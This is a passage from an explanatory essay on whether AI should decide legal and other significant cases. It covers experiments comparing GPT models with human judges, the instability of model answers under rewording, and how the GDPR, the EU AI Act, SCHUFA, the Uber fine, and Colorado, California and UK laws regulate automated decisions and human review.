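| Sorting filings | A case goes to the wrong place or waits too long | Usually, once someone notices |
| Small claims | Someone loses a modest sum | Yes, if an appeal costs less than the claim |
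| Calculating damages | A victim gets too little or too much | Yes, by comparison with similar awards |
| Finding facts | The court believes the wrong witness | Rarely, because appeal courts mostly accept the trial court's findings |
| Sentencing | Someone spends too long in prison | Only before she has served the time |
| Appeals | An earlier mistake stands | Only if a higher court takes the case |
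| Developing the law | Later cases repeat the mistake | Only when a later court or a legislature changes the rule |

Sorting can settle a case, even though it looks like clerical work. If software wrongly labels an appeal as raising an issue the court has already decided, a judge may never read it.

People might most readily accept a machine's decision in small claims. Vos (2026), in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, expects most people to be content with a rougher solution to a £50 dispute than to one over millions. In his other lecture, Vos supports using AI to assess injury damages and cites a French legal think tank, Le Club des Juristes, which considers this largely mechanical once a machine has every recent ruling. Comparing awards would certainly expose some mistakes, but not those that courts have made consistently for years.

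There is much less evidence about how well AI finds facts. The two main experiments on AI judges gave the model facts that were already settled, so they can't show whether it would recognise a lying witness. Neither experiment covered sentencing, and the 2018 bail study dealt with a prediction made before trial.

### A war crimes appeal

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the independent researcher Shivam Saran ran both experiments. In the first, reported in *Judge AI* (2026), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges and 91 law students had already decided in studies by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn.

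The case was based on a real one from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military officer had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether aiding a war crime requires help "specifically directed" at the crime. Half of the judges read an earlier ruling that supported upholding his conviction, and the other half read one that supported reversing it. The researchers also varied the officer's character, which had no legal bearing on the appeal. In one version he regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and in the other he showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal.

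GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The differences that Posner and Saran report imply roughly these shares of decisions upholding the conviction:

| Officer | Earlier ruling favours | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% |

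The earlier ruling influenced GPT-4o and the students, but the officer's character made little difference to them. The reverse was true of the judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, call the students' and judges' results "diametrically opposed". Posner and Saran describe GPT-4o as a formalist, meaning it applies legal rules whatever the consequences. They describe the judges as closer to legal realism, the view that judges also respond to fairness, policy and their own sympathies.

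These labels slightly oversimplify the results. GPT-4o still upheld about three quarters of the convictions when the earlier ruling favoured reversal, which it was free to do because the ruling was persuasive rather than binding. Most of the gap between the judges and the model comes from the first row of the table, and with 31 judges spread over four versions, a few different votes would have changed the gap a lot. The judges were also more likely to uphold the sympathetic officer's conviction when the earlier ruling favoured reversing it, which neither theory explains.

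Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They told it that judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take this into account. It mentioned the officer's good deeds but dismissed them. They also gave it Lon Fuller's story about trapped cave explorers who eat one of their party, in which five fictional judges reach conflicting opinions. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would uphold the officer's conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when it had to apply each judge's philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time.

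Sympathy did affect GPT-4o when it had to evaluate the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. But according to the paper, it was then more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic officer, the opposite of what the judges did.

Newer models gave more varied results. In 12 of 14 further runs of the experiment, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges', but some models did respond to the officer's character. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues about character because it could read only summaries of the longest documents. That seems doubtful, since those cues appeared only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

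They think the students' results count against the AI, because if GPT-4o were a better judge than professional judges, law students would be too. This doesn't quite follow. Students may be better than judges at applying a precedent they have just read, because law school trains them to do that, and much worse at running a trial. The same could be true of a language model.

### A car crash in Kansas or Nebraska

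Because few judges ever see a war crimes appeal, the second experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case. Beatrice Parker is badly hurt in a car her friend is driving. A court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

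That depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a fixed rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, who designed the experiment, took this to mean the state where both friends lived at the time. The crash always happened in one of the two states while the friends lived in the other, so the two courts should reach opposite results. Klerman and Spamann also varied which friend was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

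They had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to read the file and decide. Posner and Saran gave the same documents to GPT-5, 25 times for each of the eight versions. GPT-5 chose the "correct" law in all 200 runs and the judges in 52% of cases. Sympathy had no clear effect on either. The appendix allows a closer look at the judges:

| Court and place of accident | "Correct" law | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
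|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, accident in Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming, accident in Kansas | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota, accident in Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota, accident in Nebraska | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

Only 13 judges worked under the fixed rule, and 10 of them followed it. The other 48 worked under South Dakota's standard and made 26 of the 29 "errors". So the 52% figure depends mostly on whether that standard has a single right answer.

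Posner and Saran doubt that it does. Under the standard, judges must consider where the injury and the conduct took place as well as where the parties lived, and some of the cases in the file allow a judge not to apply the law of the shared home state. One judge chose Kansas law because the crash, the rental car and most of the medical treatment were there, which is at least arguable. If South Dakota law permits either answer, only the three judges who chose Wyoming law were clearly wrong.

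But many of the judges in South Dakota gave bad reasons. In 14 of those 26 decisions, the judge wrote that the two friends lived in different states. This was true by the time of the trial, because the driver had moved, but the standard depends on where they lived when the crash happened. GPT-4o, which Posner and Saran had tested earlier, made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions.

Some judges may have disliked the cap. The judges chose Nebraska law in 23 of the 33 cases where it was "correct" and in 19 of the 28 where it wasn't, so they chose full damages about 70% of the time whatever the law required. Two of the Wyoming judges openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid the cap. With so few judges, this pattern could be chance, and *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) concludes only that there is "at best weak evidence that the law matters".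 But a dislike of caps would not be unusual, since 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps on this kind of damages. Kansas's supreme court did so in 2019, after the experiment.

The Kansas ruling shows how developing the law differs from applying it. A judge who always enforced the cap would have been right in 2018 but wrong in 2020, because human judges had by then decided that the cap violated the right to a jury trial. A model could in principle reach the same conclusion, but an experiment that rewards following the existing rule can't show whether it would do so at the right time.

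GPT-5's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it appears. The 200 runs are closer to asking one judge the same eight questions 25 times than to testing 200 judges. The human judges had no clerks or colleagues to consult and much less time than they would have in a real case.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but o4-mini scored 79% and GPT-4.1 only 50%. GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, because it always chose the law of the state where the friends had lived. If Wyoming's courts had adopted it, they would have made the same mistake in every case like Parker's, and checking only whether its rulings were consistent would not have revealed the problem.

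### Posner's three obstacles

In an April 2026 lecture on these experiments, Posner named three obstacles to replacing judges, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. One is that AI can't reliably explain its decisions, because the plausible legal reasons it writes may not be what produced them. This is true, but his own evidence suggests that judges have the same problem. None of the judges in the war crimes study mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have influenced them, and three of the 31 gave reasons that contradicted their own rulings, which GPT-4o never did.

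Another obstacle is that judges belong to a large institution. They answer to higher courts, watch what courts elsewhere are doing and respond to political and social pressure. Voters can influence the courts through appointments, and a judge with unusual views can persuade her colleagues over time. That persuasion could not happen if one model decided every case. This seems the strongest of the three obstacles, though it applies mainly to appeals and new legal questions, since routine disputes such as an unpaid invoice rarely need a variety of judicial philosophies.

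The last is what Posner calls the paradox of the official story. Judges publicly explain their rulings as if they had only applied the law, and AI learns from those explanations, so it may learn to judge in a way that no good judge does. If developers built a model that copied real judges, it would have to decide partly on fairness or policy while writing as if it had only applied the law. Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting that.

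Posner also wants people to decide close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." For now, he and Saran can imagine AI handling low-stakes disputes that only require applying rules mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results.

### Asking the same question twice

GPT-5 gave the same answer every time, but in many other tests language models have changed theirs. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on real cases and asked leading models of the time which side should win. The models sometimes named different winners when asked exactly the same question again, even with the randomness setting at zero.

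Suppose a model favours the claimant in 70% of runs of the same case. Two people with identical cases would get different results 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A court could cut this to about 14% by running the model 11 times and taking the majority result. But this only reinforces the model's preference, so a claimant who should have lost would win 92% of the time instead of 70%.

Rewording a question can change a language model's answer as much as chance can. *Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, re-examined experiments by scholars and judges who think language models can help interpret legal texts. One experiment concerned a marriage contract that measured the length of the marriage up to the date either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted.

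In the original experiment, an OpenAI model rated the second filing as more than 100 times as likely as the first. Grimmelman and colleagues put the same question to a later version, which rated the first as more than twice as likely as the second. That version's answer also depended on how its sentence began. It rated "first" as more likely when completing a phrase about "the ... filing", but "second" as more likely in one about "the date of the ... filing". When the researchers turned the question into multiple choice, most versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 picked option A, whichever filing it stood for.

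A similar problem affected a real opinion. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, had asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and it answered yes. Grimmelman and colleagues asked the same questions and got a no. Small, random differences in how the model first defined landscaping were enough to change its second answer. (The trampoline question didn't decide the case, and Newsom ran his queries ten times in a later one.)

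These models are now several generations old, and the newest ones do better on at least some legal questions. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to tell GPT-5 that it was in an experiment and which facts the researchers had deliberately set, and it still scored 100%. But the model had a full set of briefs in Parker's case, which the designers thought had a clear answer, and small changes are most likely to matter in hard cases.

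More recent evidence from outside the law suggests the problem persists. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 AI systems that grade the output of other models. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning made the grades less consistent on all four tasks, even after allowing for how much each system's grades varied without rewording. Within one family of models, size didn't predict consistency. A court that used AI would also have to choose one wording among many, although deciding lawsuits differs from grading text.

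*Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2025) found that models' answers to constitutional questions are highly sensitive to both prompts and counterarguments. Human judges should respond to good arguments too, but a law firm with access to the court's model could exploit this sensitivity. It could test 50 versions of its brief overnight and file the one that won most often, which would give it an advantage over an opponent with no lawyer and only one version to file.

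Stable answers can also be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that several models that took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. The examiners' comments included "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' answers about the ordinary meaning of words were at best moderately correlated with those of people who had answered similar questions.

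The examiners' comment is also a problem for Volokh's proposal to accept an AI judge if experts find its opinions persuasive. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that a persuasive opinion used to be some evidence that a judge had worked through the problem, but that one from a language model is not, because the model can produce it without doing that work. A better test would combine Volokh's expert panel with repeated runs, reworded questions and cases with one relevant fact changed.

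### What courts actually do

Courts mostly use AI to help judges rather than replace them. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI* (2026) reports that 61.6% of American federal judges responding to a December 2025 survey used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 5.4% did so daily. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) explains that the researchers drew a random sample of 502 judges from all levels of the federal courts. Only 112 replied, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to do so. PYMNTS reports that two judges admitted in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors.

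Vos says that judges in China, Brazil and Argentina already use AI extensively to inform their decisions. Some Chinese courts have software that compares a proposed sentence with those in similar cases and warns the judge if the proposed sentence is unusual. In guidance from December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court said AI may assist judges but must not decide cases in their place. A warning can still strongly influence a judge, especially if she has to justify an unusual sentence to her superiors. Warnings could reduce arbitrary differences between judges, but they could also discourage a judge from being lenient when a case deserves it.

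*All Rise* (Chesterman, 2022) describes a Chinese robot judge avatar with a face and hairstyle designed by computer scientists. Such avatars have mainly guided people through court procedures, so they are weak evidence that machines decide cases in China.

Brazil's courts have tens of millions of pending cases, so sorting them is especially valuable. In 2018, the Supreme Federal Court began developing Victor, a system to recognise which appeals raise legal issues the court has already identified. In 2025, the country's National Council of Justice adopted rules that require humans to supervise AI in the courts.

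England and Wales are building a Digital Justice System under a 2022 law. Someone with a legal problem will go online to find trusted information and advice, then mediation, an ombudsman or another way to settle the dispute. If that fails, the same data will go to an online court, so they won't have to start again. Vos, who chairs the committee that makes the system's rules, says that some parts of it already use machine-made decisions but that these are not yet widespread. The system may need such decisions if he is right that AI will let many more people turn documents into an arguable claim.

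The best-known example of an AI judge, Estonia's, never existed. In 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia was planning an AI judge for claims below €7,000, and other articles and academic papers repeated the story. In 2022 Estonia's Ministry of Justice said that it had no such project and was looking at how to automate procedural steps, including some for payment orders. A payment order usually goes through because the debtor doesn't contest it, so issuing one requires much less judgment than deciding who is right.

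### An independent and impartial tribunal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights may limit countries that want to go further. It gives people the right to an independent and impartial tribunal when a court decides on their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. The European Court of Human Rights doesn't seem to have ruled on whether a machine could be such a tribunal.

The article doesn't explicitly require a tribunal to be human. The court has mostly defined a tribunal by its function of deciding questions under legal rules after a set procedure. A machine could arguably do that, and it has no personal ties to the parties or career interests.

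The case against looks stronger. To assess independence, the court considers how a tribunal's members are appointed, how long they serve and what protects them from outside pressure. In a 2020 case against Iceland, it added that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, with the necessary technical competence and moral integrity. These tests assume that the members are people. A justice ministry that could retrain an AI judge between cases would also threaten the judge's independence, because it would have much the same power as one that could replace a human judge whenever it disliked a ruling. This would matter most when the government was a party to the case.

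Similarly, Recital 61 of the European Union's AI Act says that AI can support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain a law but don't create duties. The Act's binding provisions classify AI that helps courts interpret facts and apply the law as high-risk, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such systems effectively. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, are not classified as high-risk.

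Vos worries that having people check everything a machine does would use up the time and money the machine was supposed to save. He mentions letting machines decide first and human judges hear appeals instead, though he thinks it would be hard to draw the line. The European Court of Human Rights has long accepted something similar for professional and administrative bodies, which don't have to meet every requirement of Article 6 if the person can then go to a court with full power to reconsider the case. It has been stricter with ordinary courts, which generally have to meet the standard at the first hearing, so an AI that decides first might have to operate outside the court system.

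The saving could still be large. Suppose an AI decision costs £5 and a full human hearing costs £300. If a tenth of 1,000 claimants ask for a hearing, the total is £35,000, compared with £300,000 if a judge hears everyone. But the arrangement protects people only if those with good cases appeal. American patients rarely challenge their insurers' denials, and someone who wrongly loses £50 won't pay £100 to appeal. Free hearings on request would give people in that position a real chance to reach a human judge. A court could also have judges rehear a random sample of the cases in which nobody asked for a hearing.

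## How current laws draw the line

Courts would change a lot if software decided first and anyone who asked got a human hearing. Several general laws already provide something close to this for loans, jobs and homes. These laws differ on whether companies may automate such decisions, and on how much the software must contribute to a decision before a refused applicant gets any rights.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

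*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in 1978 France barred its courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assess a person's behaviour. The EU turned the idea into a general right in 1995 and kept it in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them just as seriously. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

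European privacy regulators have said that human involvement must be more than a token review, so if a manager approves whatever the software suggests, the decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR.

A company may still automate a decision in three situations:

- it is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests;
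- the person has explicitly consented.

If a company relies on a contract or consent to let software make a decision about someone, it must at least let the person affected get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. The rule is stricter for sensitive data such as health records, which software may use for these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

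Article 22 of the GDPR treats a human decision as something people are owed but can give up. The exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract is harder to justify on that basis. A bank with loan officers can lend without an automated decision, so it is doubtful that the software is strictly necessary.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR in favour of companies. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the plan, automation could count as necessary even where a human could make the same decision, and the article's prohibition would become a permission with conditions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise text among member states dropped the change. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed their negotiating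 position in October 2026, but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Article 22 applies as it stands until those talks produce a new law.

### When a credit score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) widened Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told the woman her score but kept the weights in its formula secret. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

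The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. On those facts, the CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. It left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

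SafeRent and Workday have made much the same argument in America, that their customers make the final decision. A European tenant-screening company would struggle with that argument if landlords almost always followed its scores. The law is less clear if landlords follow them 60% of the time, because the CJEU didn't say how often is enough.

In a later case with less at stake, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to the regulator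 or a court, which decides how much she may see.

The court suggested telling people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. This would help the loan applicant in the earlier example, who couldn't tell from a ranked list of reasons that fixing either of her problems would be enough.

### What the Uber fine was for

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of European privacy regulators, gives two grounds: Uber made fully automated decisions about drivers, and it didn't tell them enough about those decisions. (An earlier fine of €290 million was for sending drivers' data outside the EU.)

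The authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Blocked drivers couldn't earn anything through Uber.

Uber has appealed. It disputes part of the finding and says it never automated permanent removals, according to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That is about €6.5 million per driver, but the count covers a single year and leaves out drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The regulator based the fine on Uber's turnover, and it came to about 1.85% of the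 2025 total, less than half the legal maximum of 4%, as Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

Uber would have been in breach even if every driver its software blocked for fraud had been cheating, because it needed either a human to review each case first or one of the exceptions to apply.

The case also shows how slowly such a prohibition can work. The drivers complained in 2020. Uber has since stopped the practice, but the fine doesn't compensate them. A Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

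### The EU AI Act's high-risk list

The EU's other main law in this area, the AI Act, comes closest to drawing the line by stakes. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. An annex lists the high-risk uses, and it treats the five fields very differently:

| Field | High-risk uses | What the list leaves out |
|---|---|---|
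| Jobs | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, assigning tasks by personal traits, monitoring | Little of importance |
| Loans | Judging people's creditworthiness or scoring their credit | Detecting financial fraud |
| Insurance | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies | Home and car insurance, and private insurers' claims decisions |
| Leases | None by name | Private landlords' decisions |
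| Court cases | Helping courts or arbitrators interpret facts and apply the law | Purely administrative work |

A public authority's software is on the list if it decides who gets essential public assistance, which can include help with housing. A private landlord's scoring software might also be covered, as credit scoring, if it mainly predicts whether an applicant will pay. But software that rejects applicants because of old eviction cases could easily fall outside the Act. If the list were based strictly on how much is at stake and how easily a decision can be reversed, it would include decisions on private leases and health insurance claims.

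Under Article 14, the people who oversee a listed system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. The company or public body using the system must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. It must also tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them and, in many cases, explain the system's role if they ask.

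None of this requires a human to consider each application. For certain kinds of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, the Act requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could have required a similar check before a loan refusal but didn't.

The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min expects the case for this kind of oversight to weaken as AI becomes more accurate than people. Min's *The ADM moment* argues that privacy law rests on self-determination instead, so better AI doesn't weaken it. This contrast is useful but oversimplified, because in the SCHUFA case the CJEU justified Article 22 partly by the risks of error and discrimination, which better software might reduce.

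The EU AI Act's duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027 but left the human oversight requirement unchanged. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

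### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Organisations that used these systems also had to manage the risks, assess the systems every year, give reasons for refusals, and let people correct their data and appeal to a human where feasible.

Businesses objected that the law was vague and expensive. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations and urged lawmakers to revise it. They delayed it, then replaced it with SB 26-189 in 2026, before it took effect. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the replacement as narrower. It centres on what individuals can learn and challenge, and applies from 1 January 2027.

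The new law is still broad, because it covers software used to "make, guide or assist" a decision, provided the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. It applies to lending, housing, employment, insurance and healthcare, and has no exemption for small organisations.

Colorado's law requires an organisation to give notice before using such a system, which it can do with a prominent public statement. It has to give a detailed explanation, including the part the software played, only after it refuses someone or offers much worse terms. The person can then ask how to correct factual mistakes in her data, but not scores, predictions or opinions. A renter with a stranger's eviction case on her report could therefore challenge that record but not the score. The law also provides for review by a trained person with the power to override the decision.

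### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but apply to fewer organisations. They cover businesses with annual revenue above roughly $28 million, and smaller ones that handle a lot of personal data or earn most of their revenue from selling it. A landlord charging $1,500 a month per flat would need more than 1,500 flats to reach that revenue. California's privacy act also exempts personal information already covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules don't apply to many loan applications. Insurance isn't on the list of covered decisions.

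For the rules to apply, the software must also substantially replace human decision-making. A business is not covered if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

Suppose an AI ranks job applicants, and a recruiter reads the ranking and the CVs before rejecting someone. If the recruiter meets California's test, the applicant has no rights under the state's rules. In Colorado the applicant probably would have rights, because the ranking influenced the decision. California's test gives employers a reason to put a capable person in charge before the decision. Applicants in Colorado have a remedy afterwards, in case that person relied too much on the software.

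Where California's rules apply, they go further than Colorado's. The business has to explain in advance how the system works and what happens to people who refuse it. It must also let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Opting out fits the view that the parties should choose between a human and an AI, provided the human alternative isn't slower or worse.

Employers don't have to offer either option if they use the software solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. None of these laws comes closer to leaving decisions to AI wherever it decides better, although the employer has to show only that its software works, not that it decides better than a recruiter. A separate California law on dismissal, SB 947, is stricter.

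### Britain's new default

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four looser articles, in force since 5 February 2026. As Rijo explains, companies may now make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, except where the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. The person affected must still be able to learn of the decision, respond to it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

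A British lender no longer has to show that it needs an automated decision or that the applicant consented. It can't avoid the safeguards by adding a human for show, because the human's involvement must be meaningful. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, one factor in whether it is meaningful is how far the decision came from profiling.

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called British AI regulation as a whole "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, and pointed out that no single body coordinates it. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also objects that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations may be less able to prevent harm.

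It found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. This is a particular problem for the new British rule, because a right to request human intervention does little for people who don't know AI was used.

### The five fields compared

The table shows the main protection each law gives the individual. "Prohibition" means software may decide alone only under an exception. "Appeal" means a human reviews the case after the decision if the individual asks.

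| | EU: GDPR | EU: AI Act, from December 2027 | UK | Colorado, from January 2027 | California, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Prohibition | Notice only | Appeal | Appeal | Appeal or opt-out, but many loans exempt |
| Insurance | Prohibition | Notice only, for life and health pricing | Appeal; prohibition if it uses health data | Appeal | Not covered; human review before medical denials under another law |
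| Jobs | Prohibition | Notice only | Appeal | Appeal | Appeal or opt-out; notice only for some hiring tests; human review before some dismissals under SB 947 |
| Leases | Prohibition | Not covered if private | Appeal | Appeal | Appeal or opt-out |
| Court cases | Prohibition in civil cases, unless a law allows it | Notice only, though a recital expects a human decision | Unclear; Vos thinks replacing judges would need legislation | Not covered | Not covered |

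("Notice only" in the AI Act column includes the right to an explanation. The duty to oversee the system comes on top, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a review of her own case.)

Australia is also starting by requiring notice. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies how software uses personal information in significant decisions, as Min notes.

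Few laws other than the GDPR require human review before a decision is made. The American rules that do are narrow, covering workers about to lose their jobs and patients about to be denied care, which fits the stakes fairly well. Giving tenants only an appeal is harder to defend, because the flat will often have gone to someone else before the appeal is heard. American lenders must explain their refusals in adverse action notices, but landlords' notices are much less informative.

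An appeal also does little about an error that affects many decisions at once. If one vendor's score keeps an applicant out of 30 jobs, she may have to challenge 30 employers, each of which sees a single ordinary rejection. The SCHUFA ruling can help because it can make the company that calculates the score responsible as well. EU privacy regulators have chosen automated recruitment as their joint enforcement priority for 2027, which might show whether they are willing to use the ruling against such companies.

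### Objections from business

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that complying with the AI Act adds €23,850 to €40,400 in costs for certain high-risk systems. A lender that makes 100,000 decisions with one system would pay about 24 to 40 cents per decision. An employer that built its own system for 200 applicants would pay €119 to €202 per applicant, quite possibly more than paying someone to read the applications. This gives small employers a reason to buy from a large vendor, which could make it more common for several employers to reject the same person because they use the same system.

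The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, has made the most detailed objections to Colorado's draft rules of October 2026. In Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, it complains that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs and that the final rules will appear only shortly before they take effect. Colorado's attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the promise isn't binding. The Chamber asks for a delay of at least a year or for the duties to be phased in.

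The draft presumes that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached the same result. One objection is that agreement is weak evidence of influence. If software and a recruiter each get 90% of yes-or-no decisions right, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree 82% of the time even if the recruiter ignores the software. But the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter reviewed the facts independently, and the employer is far better placed to prove this than the applicant is to prove the opposite.

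The draft also requires organisations to name the specific sources of the personal data they used, such as a data broker or a court. The Chamber calls this unworkable for companies with long chains of suppliers and wants them to name only categories. But a renter who learns that her record came from "public records" still doesn't know which of thousands of courts to contact. The Chamber's objection is stronger when it warns that disclosing scores could help fraudsters work out how a model behaves. Colorado could deal with that risk as the CJEU did, by letting a regulator or court examine the sensitive details.

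If someone else holds the relevant data, the draft gives the organisation 15 days to tell the applicant who has it. The Chamber wants 45 days. For a credit card, the extra month would probably do little harm. But if homes take a week to let on average, the chance that a flat is still available is about 12% after 15 days and 0.2% after 45, and the applicant can't start correcting the mistake until they know who holds the data.

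## Whether human review changes the decision

Many of the laws that protect applicants depend on a person checking what software recommends. All four views on delegation also depend on a human reviewer, even where the reviewer's only role is to catch rare disasters or hear appeals. But a reviewer who gets through 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day without breaks has under 29 seconds for each. At five minutes per case, the same work would take one person more than ten working days.

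Organisations have little reason to pay for those ten days, since they usually bought the software to save time. Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, has argued that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

More time doesn't guarantee better decisions, because reviewers can fail in two opposite ways. They may accept a wrong output or overrule a right one. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. If the reviewer corrects a share *q* of its mistakes but wrongly changes a share *o* of its correct outputs, then:

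error rate after review = *e*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The table shows what happens to 1,000 cases when a reviewer corrects half of the AI's mistakes and wrongly changes 5% of its correct outputs.

| | AI wrong in 20% of cases | AI wrong in 4% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before review | 200 | 40 |
| Mistakes the reviewer corrects | 100 | 20 |
| Mistakes the reviewer adds | 40 | 48 |
| Mistakes after review | 140 | 68 |

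The same reviewer improves the weaker system and makes the better one worse. (The table counts all mistakes equally. A reviewer who prevents 20 wrongful foreclosures and lets 48 borrowers skip a payment they could have made has probably still done some good.)

### Two bail studies with opposite results

The best evidence on real decisions comes from bail hearings, where two studies reached different conclusions about whether judges improve on a risk score.

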